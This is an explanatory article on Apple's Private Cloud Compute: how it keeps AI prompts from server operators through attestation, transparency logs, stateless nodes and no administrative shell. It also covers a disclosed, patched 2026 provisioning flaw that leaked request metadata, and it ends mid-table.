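# Apple Private Cloud Compute and AI servers built without privileged operator access

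## Why AI servers normally expose user data to their operators

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for AI requests that are too demanding for the user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. With most AI services, the operator (the company that runs the servers, including its staff and contractors) can read whatever users send. Apple designed PCC so that nobody except the user, not even Apple's administrators, can read a request.

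Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on 10 June 2024. On 24 October 2024 it gave outside researchers a security guide, the server software, part of the source code and tools for testing the software on a Mac (Apple, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). On 8 June 2026 Apple extended PCC to machines in Google's data centres.

### Why the server needs readable text

A language model answers a prompt by running a long calculation. Software on the server cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The result is a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This arithmetic depends on the real values of the input.

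Ordinary encryption hides data from the server that would process it. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that nobody else can learn anything about the content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. A summary reveals something about the content, so a server that holds only the ciphertext, the scrambled form of the message, cannot write one. This limit follows from the mathematical definition of secure encryption, so a better model would not remove it.

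Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage can work without their servers reading messages because the servers only pass them along. One phone encrypts the message, the platform carries the ciphertext, and the other phone decrypts it. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) argues that the spread of encrypted messaging and backups since about 2011 took a lot of engineering but was relatively simple because no server had to process the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, also explains that end-to-end encryption protects privacy largely by preventing the service from computing on user data, which a cloud model has to do.

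Running the model on the phone avoids the problem. Apple does this where it can, with a local model of about three billion parameters, according to Knodel and colleagues. But a phone's processing power, memory and battery are too limited for the larger models.

An ordinary AI service encrypts the connection between the phone and the data centre, but that protection ends on the operator's side, where the server holds the request and the reply in memory as unencrypted text. The server also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that presents an open-source counterpart to PCC, cites research showing that a user's prompt can be reconstructed from this cache alone. An operator who controls both the hardware and the software can read all of this data. If the AI company rents its machines,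 the cloud company that owns them can also inspect the memory.

### Three weaknesses of ordinary cloud AI

AI companies usually deal with this exposure through privacy promises and internal rules. Apple named three weaknesses in that approach.

If a provider says it does not record prompts, outside researchers generally cannot confirm it, and the provider itself often has no lasting way to enforce it. Prompts can end up in logs without any bad faith. A new version of the service may add a routine log that happens to capture them. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many servers and often decrypts it on the way, may record thousands of requests while an engineer is tracking down a fault. In the talk *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, Mortensen (2025), the founder of a company that sells a similar service, recalls that the security firm Wiz found a database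 of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories. DeepSeek broke no promise about logging in that account, so the case shows only that prompts do get logged and that logs can leak.

Users also cannot see which software handles their data, and providers tend to treat the details as trade secrets. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because a user's phone or browser would still need a way to confirm that the server runs the published version and that nobody has changed it since. When Apple wrote about this problem in June 2024, no such method was in wide use, although Intel and Amazon offered specialised ones.

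The last weakness is privileged access, an administrator's power to log in to, inspect or change a running server beyond what ordinary users can do. Engineers who repair large services commonly use a remote shell such as SSH, which lets them type commands on the server from elsewhere. A company may carefully control who gets this access, but it can do little to limit what they do with it. An engineer may accidentally copy user data while backing up a failing server, and a criminal who steals the engineer's password can copy it too. PCC's design depends on a distinction Mortensen draws between banning the use of SSH, which leaves this access possible, and building a server without SSH, which removes it.

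Apple had a product to sell when it drew up this list. But in *PCC* (2024), a commentary published the same week, the independent security firm Trail of Bits agreed with Apple's points about verification and invisible software. The firm had its own evidence for the point about invisible software, because it had demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the server loads them.

### Why computing on encrypted data is not yet a substitute

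A server normally can do nothing useful with ciphertext, but fully homomorphic encryption lets it add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the user's device can read it, so the operator would never hold the plaintext.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Current systems for running language models on encrypted data mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. CKKS can add, multiply and shift those numbers but cannot directly compute an exponential or a division, so programmers must approximate these with additions and multiplications. A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it through an operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*,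 measured a single bootstrap at 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre AI chip. Producing one token with a small model took 1,072 bootstraps.

Processing a prompt under encryption has become much faster during 2026. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds on one H100 to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, or about 1.4 tokens per second, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *OpenPcc* gives about 0.2 tokens per second for an older system, THOR. That figure is probably also for processing input, since THOR runs BERT-base, which does not generate text.

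Generating an answer under homomorphic encryption remains extremely slow. For every token, most earlier systems need the user's device to decrypt the scores, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat moved that loop onto the server so that the device can go offline. With GPT-2 small, a model far smaller than Llama-3-8B, their system takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. For Llama-3-8B, they project 0.44 hours per token for the bootstraps alone, even with a short context. *OpenPcc* reports 88 tokens per second for that model on an H100 under hardware protection, more than 100,000 times faster than the homomorphic projection.

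In January 2025 Green wrote that homomorphic encryption worked only for very small models, and he expected that barrier to last a long time. The 2026 results show that larger models can now read encrypted prompts, but his doubt still holds for generating text at a usable speed.

Secure multi-party computation instead splits the request into shares that reveal nothing individually and gives them to different parties, which run the model together by exchanging messages. It is also slow. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a seven-billion-parameter model, needed about five minutes per token with three parties. Fan and colleagues add that these protocols need many rounds of communication and move large volumes of data. The protocols also typically assume that the parties do not collude, so a user would still have to rely on a promise from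 several organisations to keep their shares apart.

PCC therefore decrypts each request on the server and tries to prevent the operator from accessing it. Green calls this a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" because it depends on Apple getting a great deal of complicated hardware and software right. But he considers PCC much better than servers that employees can presumably log in to.

### The building blocks of a checkable server

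PCC and similar systems combine several older security techniques. An example shows what each one contributes. Bob's server runs a program that summarises emails, and Alice wants to use it without letting Bob read hers.

Bob first compiles his program into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the server executes. He then runs the binary through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. The hash therefore identifies this exact binary, and engineers call a hash used this way a measurement.

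Next, Bob digitally signs the hash with a private key that only he holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from his key and that nobody has altered the binary since.

Secure boot uses such signatures when the server starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of software before running it, that software checks the next piece, and so on up to Bob's program. An intruder's unsigned program will not start. Secure boot still doesn't protect Alice from Bob, who could sign a second version of the program that saves a copy of every email.

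A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates the program's memory from the rest of the machine while the program runs, and usually encrypts it. If Bob logs in to the host computer and copies that memory, he gets ciphertext.

Alice still needs remote attestation to learn which version of the program is running. When her phone requests it, the server returns a statement containing the measurement of the loaded software and a public key for encrypting requests. The statement is signed with a key held in the hardware. The phone checks the signature and the measurement, and only then encrypts the email to that public key. The signature has to cover the public key because otherwise Bob could forward a genuine statement from an honest machine and attach his own key.

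Alice has to trust the key in the hardware and the company that certified it as belonging to a genuine chip, because her checks can't go beyond them. Together they form the root of trust. If the company certified a key that Bob had made up, every later check would pass without proving anything.

The phone also needs a list of acceptable measurements, which would be worthless if Bob could secretly edit it. He therefore publishes the measurements in a public append-only log, also called a transparency log. He can add entries, but cryptographic proofs expose any attempt to remove them or otherwise change the log's history. In Mortensen's illustration, an entry records that Bob signed a binary with a particular hash on 1 November 2024.

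Suppose Bob installs the version that copies emails. Its hash differs from the logged one, so Alice's phone sends nothing. Bob can log the new hash too, but then the rogue version is public, and anyone who examines the published binary may find the copying code. Someone does have to examine it, because a log entry proves only that Bob published the binary, not that it is harmless.

### Apple's five requirements

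Apple set five requirements for PCC in June 2024. They apply to every PCC node (the server on which a request becomes readable) and to the system around it.

- Stateless computation: PCC uses personal data only to answer the user's request, makes it available to nobody else even during processing, and keeps none of it after returning the response.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits must secure every privacy promise, without relying on outside components such as a load balancer.
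- No privileged runtime access: the system contains no interface through which Apple's staff could get around the protections, even during an outage, and no means of adding one while it runs.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after the data of one chosen user without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system, which others would be likely to detect.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run that same software.

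Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* kept all five unchanged for the Google Cloud machines in June 2026.

Apple calls a guarantee enforceable if researchers could confirm it given enough access to the system. Verifiable transparency commits Apple to giving them that access. Of the five ideas, Trail of Bits considered non-targetability the newest for AI services. Apple explained it by contrast with a traditional cloud service in which every application server holds the credentials for the entire database. An attacker who breaks into any one of those servers can read every user's data, including that of people who are not using the service at the time.

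## How the server is built to keep operators out and keep no data

Apple's "no privileged runtime access" requirement bans any interface that bypasses a PCC node's privacy guarantees. It also bans any way of adding such an interface while the node is running, such as loading extra software. Engineers may still have tools for managing a node, as long as none of them exposes user data.

Most companies rely instead on access control, which leaves a way into the server and restricts who may use it. An engineer may need a colleague's approval and a login that expires after an hour, and the company may record the session. Managers can relax these rules in an emergency, and an engineer who meets them all can still get into the server.

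A no-logging promise only restricts what the operator stores, so a company could keep it while an engineer watched prompts arrive in the server's memory. Blocking operator access is also insufficient on its own, because a server that nobody can log in to could still automatically send every prompt to an outside log. PCC needs protection against both risks, so Apple requires stateless computation in addition to blocking operator access.

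The requirement covers only "runtime", when a node has started and is handling requests. Apple still writes and signs the software, configures the machines and decides when to replace them. The company used the iPhone as its model. It also writes and signs the iPhone's operating system, but the phone's file encryption prevents Apple from disabling or guessing the passcode.

### From power-on to the first request

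The original PCC nodes use Apple's chips and run a reduced, hardened version of iOS and macOS. The steps below apply to these nodes. Apple explained in June 2026 that PCC in Google's data centres runs on Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Any mechanism that depends on Apple's chips therefore needs a substitute there.

When a node powers on, Secure Boot checks the signature on each layer of software before running it, so an administrator cannot start the node with an altered operating system. The administrator can still restart the node, and Apple can sign an updated operating system that will pass the same check.

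The node then has to install the rest of its software. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by Sentry, a security firm whose researcher found a flaw at this stage, explains the process. It begins with darwin-init, a program that runs as root, the account with full control over the system's files. Darwin-init fetches the node's configuration and downloads the packages it needs. Apple calls each package a cryptex, a signed and sealed bundle of code and data.

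Darwin-init installs the packages one at a time and compares the result with the configuration. It then restarts all ordinary programs without restarting the core of the operating system. If any package fails to install, the node hangs and provides no service. This stage does little to restrict the operator, because whoever controls the configuration influences what the node installs and how its programs behave.

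The node runs only code listed in its trust cache, which Apple signs and approves for that specific node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the chip, loads the list in a way that prevents later changes. A program missing from the list will not run, even if an administrator manages to copy it onto the disk. Administrators therefore cannot install an extra diagnostic tool on a malfunctioning machine, which is a routine part of maintaining other servers. Apple would have to include the tool in a new software release and restart the node with it.

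PCC nodes block just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code while running and then executes it. Web browsers use this technique to run the JavaScript in a page. If PCC nodes allowed it, the list of permitted programs would offer little protection, because an attacker could use it to add new code to a permitted program.

Apple protects the model files the same way as the code, with the technology that seals a Mac's system files against changes. This should stop attacks such as the one Trail of Bits demonstrated, which swapped model weights. But an administrator may still be able to change settings that the permitted programs read, because the trust cache covers only code.

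Apple also left out the usual ways into a running server. A PCC node has no remote shell, no interactive debugger and none of the tools that debugging requires, and nobody can switch on Developer Mode, the setting that enables debugging on an iPhone. The trust cache would have stopped a shell from loading new programs, but Apple removed the shell because open-ended access would give an attacker many ways to undermine the system. An intruder might, for example, use approved commands to find files and copy them elsewhere.

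An engineer therefore cannot inspect a faulty node from the inside, or save the memory of the program running the model to study later. The engineer can read the metrics the node is allowed to send out, restart the machine, or take it out of service.

### While the node handles a request

The user's device encrypts each request to the public keys of nodes it has checked. Each node's Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying or extracting the matching private key, so an administrator who records the traffic entering the data centre cannot decrypt it on another machine. Load balancers forward the requests but cannot read them, though whoever runs the network can still delay or drop traffic.

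Once the node has decrypted the request, a software bug could give an outsider the access that Apple has denied to its own staff. An attacker might, for instance, send a request that takes over the program reading it. Apple uses several defences against this:

- The code that receives and distributes requests is in Swift, a programming language that prevents common memory errors.
- The first stage of processing has its own address space, a region of memory separate from the later stages.
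- Sandboxing confines a program to the files and services it needs.
- Pointer authentication helps the processor detect attempts to divert a program by tampering with the memory addresses it uses.

These defences make a takeover harder without ruling it out.

Apple's engineers still need to know whether the service is working, but PCC nodes have no general-purpose log because one could capture prompts by accident. Only log entries and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the node, and several independent layers of review are meant to catch any that might contain user data. In October 2024 Apple published the source code of splunkloggingd, the program that filters outgoing logs.

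Under this design, an administrator cannot start recording prompts during an outage. Apple can still add a field to the logs in a later release, and even a harmless-looking field can reveal something about a prompt. For example, a count of input tokens shows roughly how long the prompt was.

### How the node discards data

Mortensen illustrated stateless computation by imagining a server without a disk, according to conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of the talk. A PCC node does have a disk, but at every restart its Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for the data volume, the part of the disk that programs can write to. It never stores those keys permanently. Nobody can decrypt data written before the restart, so an administrator cannot read it by moving the disk to another computer.

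Data in memory needs different treatment, because a node handles many requests between restarts. The program that runs the model deletes a request's data after completing it, and that has to include the key-value cache. Apple also periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, so that anything a bug leaves behind does not build up in a long-running program.

The deletion after each request depends on correct software. The other two measures do not depend on that deletion, but they take effect only at intervals, which Apple's 2024 post does not specify. If the deletion failed, parts of a request could therefore remain in memory for some time after the user had received the answer, but an administrator would still have no shell or debugger to read them with.

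### Conversations that continue across requests

In 2024 Apple promised that a node would keep no user data in any form after returning the response. Its security guide now describes services that are harder to reconcile with that wording. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, reproduces an expanded contents list for the guide and dates it to 7 July 2026. The list includes a Multi-Turn Agent that handles conversations and tool use over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state".

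A model cannot answer a follow-up question such as "And what about Tuesday?" without the earlier messages. Either the user's device can store the conversation and resend all of it with each new message, which lets the server delete everything after every reply, or the server can keep some of the conversation until the next message arrives.

Apple's phrase suggests that the server keeps something. This might be only technical information about the connection, but an agent that coordinates a conversation probably needs some of its content. In that case, user data outlives the response to an individual message, and the 2024 promise holds for this service only if "the response" means the end of the whole session. Apple may well read the promise that way, since it said in June 2026 that its requirement of stateless computation had not changed. The word "bounded" implies a limit, but the guide's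 description does not specify whether the limit is on time, the amount of data or the number of messages.

Keeping a conversation on the server gives administrators no new means of access. However, a compromised node would hold a user's data for longer, and an attacker could obtain several messages at once.

The guide also lists an agent that runs on proxy nodes and calls tools on other PCC nodes, so several machines may have to delete their part of the same request. When a service needs data from servers outside the protected system, it can use private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which records the service looks up.

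Besides answering text prompts, PCC now describes home security videos, generates images and produces speech. Each addition brings more software that handles personal data and must delete it properly. Compressed video and images carry a further risk because a malicious file can exploit a bug in the program that decodes it. Apple decodes these files in a worker isolated from the programs that use the decoded pictures.

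### Settings that can change while a node runs

According to the same contents list, PCC nodes have properties that Apple can configure at runtime. They can also receive "cloud-distributed assets", files that help manage a node's behaviour between restarts. Separate appendices cover the programs that read runtime configuration and the node's general configuration. The page on management and operations mentions "debug capabilities" that take account of privacy.

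These features are compatible with the ban on loading new software because a setting can only select among things a permitted program can already do. A setting's effect on privacy depends on the program. A limit on the number of simultaneous requests would reveal nothing about users, but a setting that chose where the node sends its logs could let an attacker reach user data without any new code.

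Debugging functions also vary widely in the access they give. A node could return a fixed set of fault reports without exposing a request, but a tool that let an engineer read a program's memory would break the 2024 rules. To confirm that operators have no privileged access, an outside researcher therefore has to examine the adjustable settings and debugging functions as well as the list of permitted programs.

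### A flaw in the provisioning software

In 2026 security researcher Drinor Selmanaj showed how an attacker could misuse such a setting. He found a flaw (CVE-2026-20685) in darwin-init, the program that sets up a node before its normal protections start. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty for the discovery. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) identifies Selmanaj as the founder of Sentry.

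Darwin-init downloads archives and unpacks them into a temporary folder. It did not check the file names inside one type of archive, so a specially written name could place a file outside that folder, a flaw known as path traversal. Because darwin-init runs as root, an attacker could plant files elsewhere on the data volume this way.

The planted files were still there when the node's ordinary programs restarted at the end of the set-up. That restart does not change the disk keys. According to Apple's description, a full restart would have made the files unreadable. But an attacker who still controlled the set-up could have planted them again.

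Sentry explains that two safeguards could have prevented the attack. One was a function to validate the packages' configuration, but this function was empty in Apple's published source code. The other was an optional hash in the configuration that would have exposed an altered package, but Selmanaj left it out.

Selmanaj then used the flaw to plant a configuration file for splunkloggingd, the log filter. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the program starts when it finds such a file, and that it sent the node's logs to a server Selmanaj controlled. The ban on unapproved code did not prevent this because the program was Apple's own and approved. The software check by a user's device would not have revealed the change either, because it did not cover files on the data volume.

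The logs contained information about requests:

- identifiers for the app and the request
- the type of task
- data that groups devices together
- the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer
- response times

Apple's source code marks some of these fields as information that should not appear in public logs. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the text of prompts and answers did not leak. That page is an automated summary of news reports, but the more detailed list from Cyber Security News contains no prompts or answers either.

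Selmanaj ran the tests only in Apple's Virtual Research Environment (VRE), a tool for running PCC server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. The VRE runs the same ordinary programs as a real node, but Apple adapted its boot process and operating-system core for the virtual machine. Real nodes very probably had the flaw too, since Apple listed its PCC server software as affected. It is less certain that the whole attack would have worked in a data centre, where Apple controls the configuration and the network.

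MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, states that Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3 by improving file path validation. The record appeared on 18 May 2026, so the fix existed more than ten weeks before Sentry published its account on 31 July.

The record also includes a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which came from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, not from Apple as Cyber Security News reports. CISA listed no known exploitation of the flaw. It rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high and recorded no effect on the system's integrity. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that writes files as root, but CISA made it before Sentry had published the details.

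The attacker would have needed a position close to the operator's own. Apple's description in the record refers to an attacker "in a privileged network position", and the size of the bounty fits this. Apple offers up to $150,000 for obtaining request data or other sensitive user information from such a position, compared with $250,000 for a remote attack that obtains request data.

In Selmanaj's demonstration, the attacker also supplied the node's configuration, so they could omit the hash. If Apple's production configurations always included the hash, someone who could only intercept and replace the downloads would have failed. An administrator who sets up nodes, or an intruder with that administrator's access, would have had a better chance.

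Apple's requirement is supposed to protect users from the server's operators. Before the fix, anyone who controlled the configuration might have been able to extract information about users' requests, though apparently not their content. The fix closes this route, but the operator still supplies the configuration.

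## How a device checks which software a server runs

The protections in a PCC node's software help users only if the node runs that software. A user's device cannot inspect the node directly, so before sending a request, it uses remote attestation and the transparency log to check the software.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the compiled programs on a Mac and an iPhone to work out how Apple's devices do this. When someone uses an AI feature, a background program decides whether the local model can handle the task. In macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting a text stayed on the Mac, while summarising it or turning it into a table required PCC. The device does not tell the user about this decision and has no setting that limits Apple Intelligence to the local model. If a task needs PCC, a program called privatecloudcomputed checks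 the nodes and sends the request. Both devices followed Apple's published protocol, except for some deviations in the tokens that authorise requests.

### From measurement to encryption

Before a node enters service, Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a unique identifier in the node's Secure Enclave. Devices send nothing to a node without a valid certificate. While setting up the node, Apple also compares its measurements with the approved values in the log, according to the company's system description in EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of the set-up process.

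The check for a request then has five steps:

1. The node measures the software it has loaded.
2. Its Secure Enclave signs a statement containing the measurement and a public encryption key.
3. The user's device verifies the node's certificate and the signature on the statement.
4. The device looks for the measurement in the transparency log.
5. If all these checks succeed, the device encrypts the request for that node.

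The measurement has to be the same on every node that runs the same release, or the device could not find it in the log, but Apple approves the software separately for each node. The contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes an appendix on "canonicalization", or putting data into a standard form. It covers how to derive a release from the signed ticket that Secure Boot uses. The conversion presumably leaves out whatever differs between nodes.

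The device encrypts the request with a payload key, then encrypts that small key separately to the public key of each node that passed the check. Any of these nodes can answer, and the device doesn't have to encrypt a long document several times. A node that failed the check receives no usable copy of the payload key, so it could not read a request that a load balancer sent it by mistake.

When a request needs more than one node, the node that receives it can check the other nodes' attestations on behalf of the user's device. The guide calls this transitive trust. The device relies on the checking code in the node it has already verified, so a bug in that code could let the user's data reach a machine the device would have rejected.

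The machines in Google's data centres have no Secure Enclave, so Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a TEE so that the host computer cannot read it. This virtual machine accepts no outside input, which makes it harder to attack than the one that reads users' requests. If a compromised component could leak user data, the roots of trust behind its attestation must come from at least two independent vendors. Devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

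### The acceptance rule

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the usual rule for accepting a server as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

Here B is the server's software, m(B) is its measurement, and L is the set of measurements in the authorised transparency log. VerifyAttestation(m(B)) is true if the signed statement of the measurement is valid. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is a member of". The device accepts the server if A(B) is true.

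For PCC, verifying the attestation involves both a certificate and a signature. The rule for a node N can therefore be written out more fully:

A(N) = Cert(c, k) ∧ Sig(k, s, m, p) ∧ (m ∈ L)

- c is the certificate Apple issued for the node, and k is the signature-checking key it certifies.
- Cert(c, k) is true if the certificate is valid and belongs to that key.
- m is the measurement of the node's software, and p is the public key for encrypting requests.
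- s is the Secure Enclave's signature on m and p together.
- Sig(k, s, m, p) is true if the signature matches the key, the measurement and the encryption key.
- L is again the set of logged measurements.

All three conditions have to hold. An ordinary computer that claims to run a logged release fails the certificate check. A genuine PCC node running an unlogged release has a valid certificate and signature, but its measurement is not in L. If someone replaces p with their own encryption key, the signature no longer matches.

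The formula does not account for retiring old software. Since nobody can remove an entry from the log unnoticed, a release with a known flaw stays in L. As written, the rule would still accept a node running a version with the darwin-init flaw that Selmanaj found. A working system therefore also needs a way to reject outdated releases, such as an expiry date for each entry.

Both the certificate and the statement depend on digital signatures. Anyone who could forge these signatures could claim a logged measurement for any machine, so the log would offer no protection. The only signature algorithm Apple names in its introductory post is RSA Blind Signatures, which it uses for single-use credentials that authorise a request without identifying the user. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet,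 but they named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect PCC.

### How an append-only log works

Transparency.dev, a project that develops transparency log software, defines a transparency log as an append-only, globally consistent list whose operator can efficiently prove what the list contains and that nobody has rewritten it.

These proofs usually come from a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash called the root. Suppose a log contains four software releases, e₁ to e₄. H is the hash function, and the symbol ‖ means that two pieces of data are joined end to end. The operator first hashes each entry:

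h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂), h₃ = H(e₃), h₄ = H(e₄)

It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

Hashing these two results together gives the root:

R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The operator signs R along with the number of entries. Changing one character of e₁ would change h₁, which would change h₁₂ and then R. The short root therefore commits the operator to every entry in the log and to their order.

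An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a phone has the signed root R and is checking whether e₃ is included. The operator sends it h₄ and h₁₂. The phone computes h₃ from e₃, hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄, and hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together to get a root. If that root equals R, e₃ is in the log. To fake this proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find different data that led to the same hash, which is infeasible.

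The phone needed two hashes to check a log of four entries. The number grows by one each time the log doubles, so checking a log of a million entries takes about 20. A phone can therefore run the check without downloading the whole log.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a researcher saved the root h₁₂ when the log held only e₁ and e₂. The log now has four entries, and the operator presents its root R and sends h₃₄ as the proof. The researcher computes H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) using the saved h₁₂. If the result equals R, the first two entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted e₂ or swapped it for a harmless release, the result would not equal R.

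A phone mainly needs the inclusion proof to decide whether to send a request. Consistency proofs are more useful to people who watch the log over time, and Apple's research tools include a command for checking them. If nobody watched the log, the operator could rewrite an old part of it, and phones that hadn't kept an earlier root would not detect the change.

Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for designers of such systems, distinguishes between logs that anyone can read and logs that anyone can submit entries to. Outsiders can read Apple's log and ask for proofs, but submissions from them would serve little purpose because only Apple can approve PCC software.

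### If different users see different logs

The proofs above refer to one root, and they can't show that everyone has received the same one. Suppose Apple, or a thief with the key that signs the log, maintains two versions of the log. Both begin with e₁, e₂ and e₃. The public version ends with the ordinary release e₄, while the other ends with e₄′, a release that copies prompts. The altered entry produces a different root, R′.

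A phone that receives only R′ gets a valid inclusion proof for e₄′. It can also get a valid consistency proof from the old two-entry log, because the first two entries are the same. The phone then accepts a node running the rogue release. Researchers who see only R find four ordinary releases and have no reason to investigate. This attack, known as a split view, would let the operator run rogue software for selected users without it appearing in the log that researchers inspect.

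Anyone who compares the two roots can detect a split view. Both are supposed to describe the same log of four entries, so they should be identical, and the operator's signature on each would be strong evidence of the deception. But it is hard to ensure that someone compares them. Transparency.dev describes one solution, in which independent parties called witnesses check whether a log has remained append-only and then countersign its latest root. If phones accepted only countersigned roots, the operator would need the witnesses' help to show a phone a false log.

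To qualify for Apple's programme, a log of website certificates must not present a split view, meaning conflicting versions of its Merkle tree shown to different parties. With PCC, however, Apple both writes the software and controls the log. Apple has not mentioned outside witnesses in its PCC announcements. When it released the research tools in October 2024, a commenter on Hacker News asked it to add witness countersignatures, which suggests that the log had none at the time.

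Users have some ability to check afterwards, because Apple's devices can produce an Apple Intelligence Report that includes transparency data about PCC. A researcher could compare a release recorded there with the public log, and a release missing from the log would be evidence of a split view. But the device would already have sent the request by then. The researcher would also need a report from someone the attacker had targeted, and few people are likely to inspect these reports.

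### When Apple publishes the software

A measurement identifies a piece of software without showing what is in it. Researchers need the binaries to inspect a release, and Apple may publish those after it publishes the measurement.

Devices refuse to send requests to a node unless the measurement of its software is in the log, so Apple has to log each release before nodes can use it. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner.

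For up to 90 days, a node can therefore process real requests with software that no outsider has been able to examine. Apple cannot later publish different binaries from the ones that ran, because the published binaries have to match the logged measurement. However, a rogue release could still be used and then removed from the data centre before any outsider could examine it, and a government might order Apple to deploy one.

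Apple has a plausible security reason for the delay. PCC's operating system shares much of its code with iOS, so a new server release may contain the fix for a flaw that iPhones still have. An attacker could find the flaw by comparing the new binaries with the previous ones. Linking publication to software updates gives users a chance to install the fix first. This would justify holding back a release until an update only if the release contained such a fix.

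No one seems to have published data on how much of the 90 days Apple normally takes to release the binaries. Outsiders could find out without Apple's help by noting when each new measurement appears in the log and then trying every day to download the matching binaries with Apple's tools. Until someone does this, users can rely only on the maximum delay that Apple promised.

Apple promised only to publish parts of the source code periodically, with no comparable deadline. It opened the public repository on 24 October 2024 and updated it on 11 April 2025, and possibly on other dates. In its June 2026 announcement, Apple promised that all binaries for the nodes in Google's data centres would be published, but did not repeat the 90-day limit. It also warned that these nodes would receive the full set of protections gradually over the summer preview period.

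### What researchers receive

Apple first gave the research material to auditors and selected researchers in the weeks after it announced PCC. Since October 2024, anyone has been able to download it. Apple publishes binaries of the operating system, the applications and all other relevant executables for every production release, and researchers can compare the binaries' hashes with the log.

They also include the firmware for iBoot, the bootloader that starts the operating system, and sepOS, the software of the Secure Enclave, in plaintext, a first for any Apple platform. The attestation is only as reliable as this code, which starts the node and signs the statement. If Apple published the firmware only in encrypted form, researchers could confirm its hash but could not look for mistakes in it.

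Apple has released source code for both the server and device sides of the check. The CloudAttestation project builds and validates the node's statement, and the Thimble project contains privatecloudcomputed, the program that runs on the user's device. Apple also released the code of the VRE tools. The code's licence allows only limited use, and its stated purpose in the repository is security research and verification.

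Apple has published only a selection of PCC's source code, and researchers cannot compile it into exactly the binaries Apple ships, because Apple offers no reproducible builds. To study the rest, they have to read machine instructions. Dittmar and colleagues found that the binaries also lack symbols, the names programmers give to functions and variables. Researchers can still analyze the binaries without symbols, but a large system takes much longer to understand.

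The VRE lets researchers watch the software run on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. It includes a virtual Secure Enclave. Researchers can start a published release, send it a prompt, attach a debugger and change the code. According to Husain and Nguyen, they can also install their own software packages and give programs any permissions. Production nodes block all of this, so researchers can study how PCC handles a prompt without access to other people's data. Dittmar and colleagues report that others have adapted the VRE to run a virtual iPhone.

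The VRE comes with demonstration models, but outsiders cannot download the weights of Apple's production models or run them there. Dittmar and colleagues could test a production model only by sending questions to Apple's servers. Apple offered no public interface for this, so the researchers turned off two security features on a Mac and wrote a chat program to pass requests to privatecloudcomputed. Apple's limits allowed about 1,000 requests before a credential stopped working for the day. Between December 2025 and early March 2026, the researchers repeated selected questions and got the same results, so they concluded that the model had not changed.

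Secret weights make the privacy claim harder to check, but less so than secret code would, because weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. They matter more when a model can use tools, because they influence which tool it calls and what information it passes on. Demonstration models may differ from the production model in both respects.

Apple also pays for reports of flaws in PCC. Apple's October 2024 announcement set these maximum rewards:

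| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
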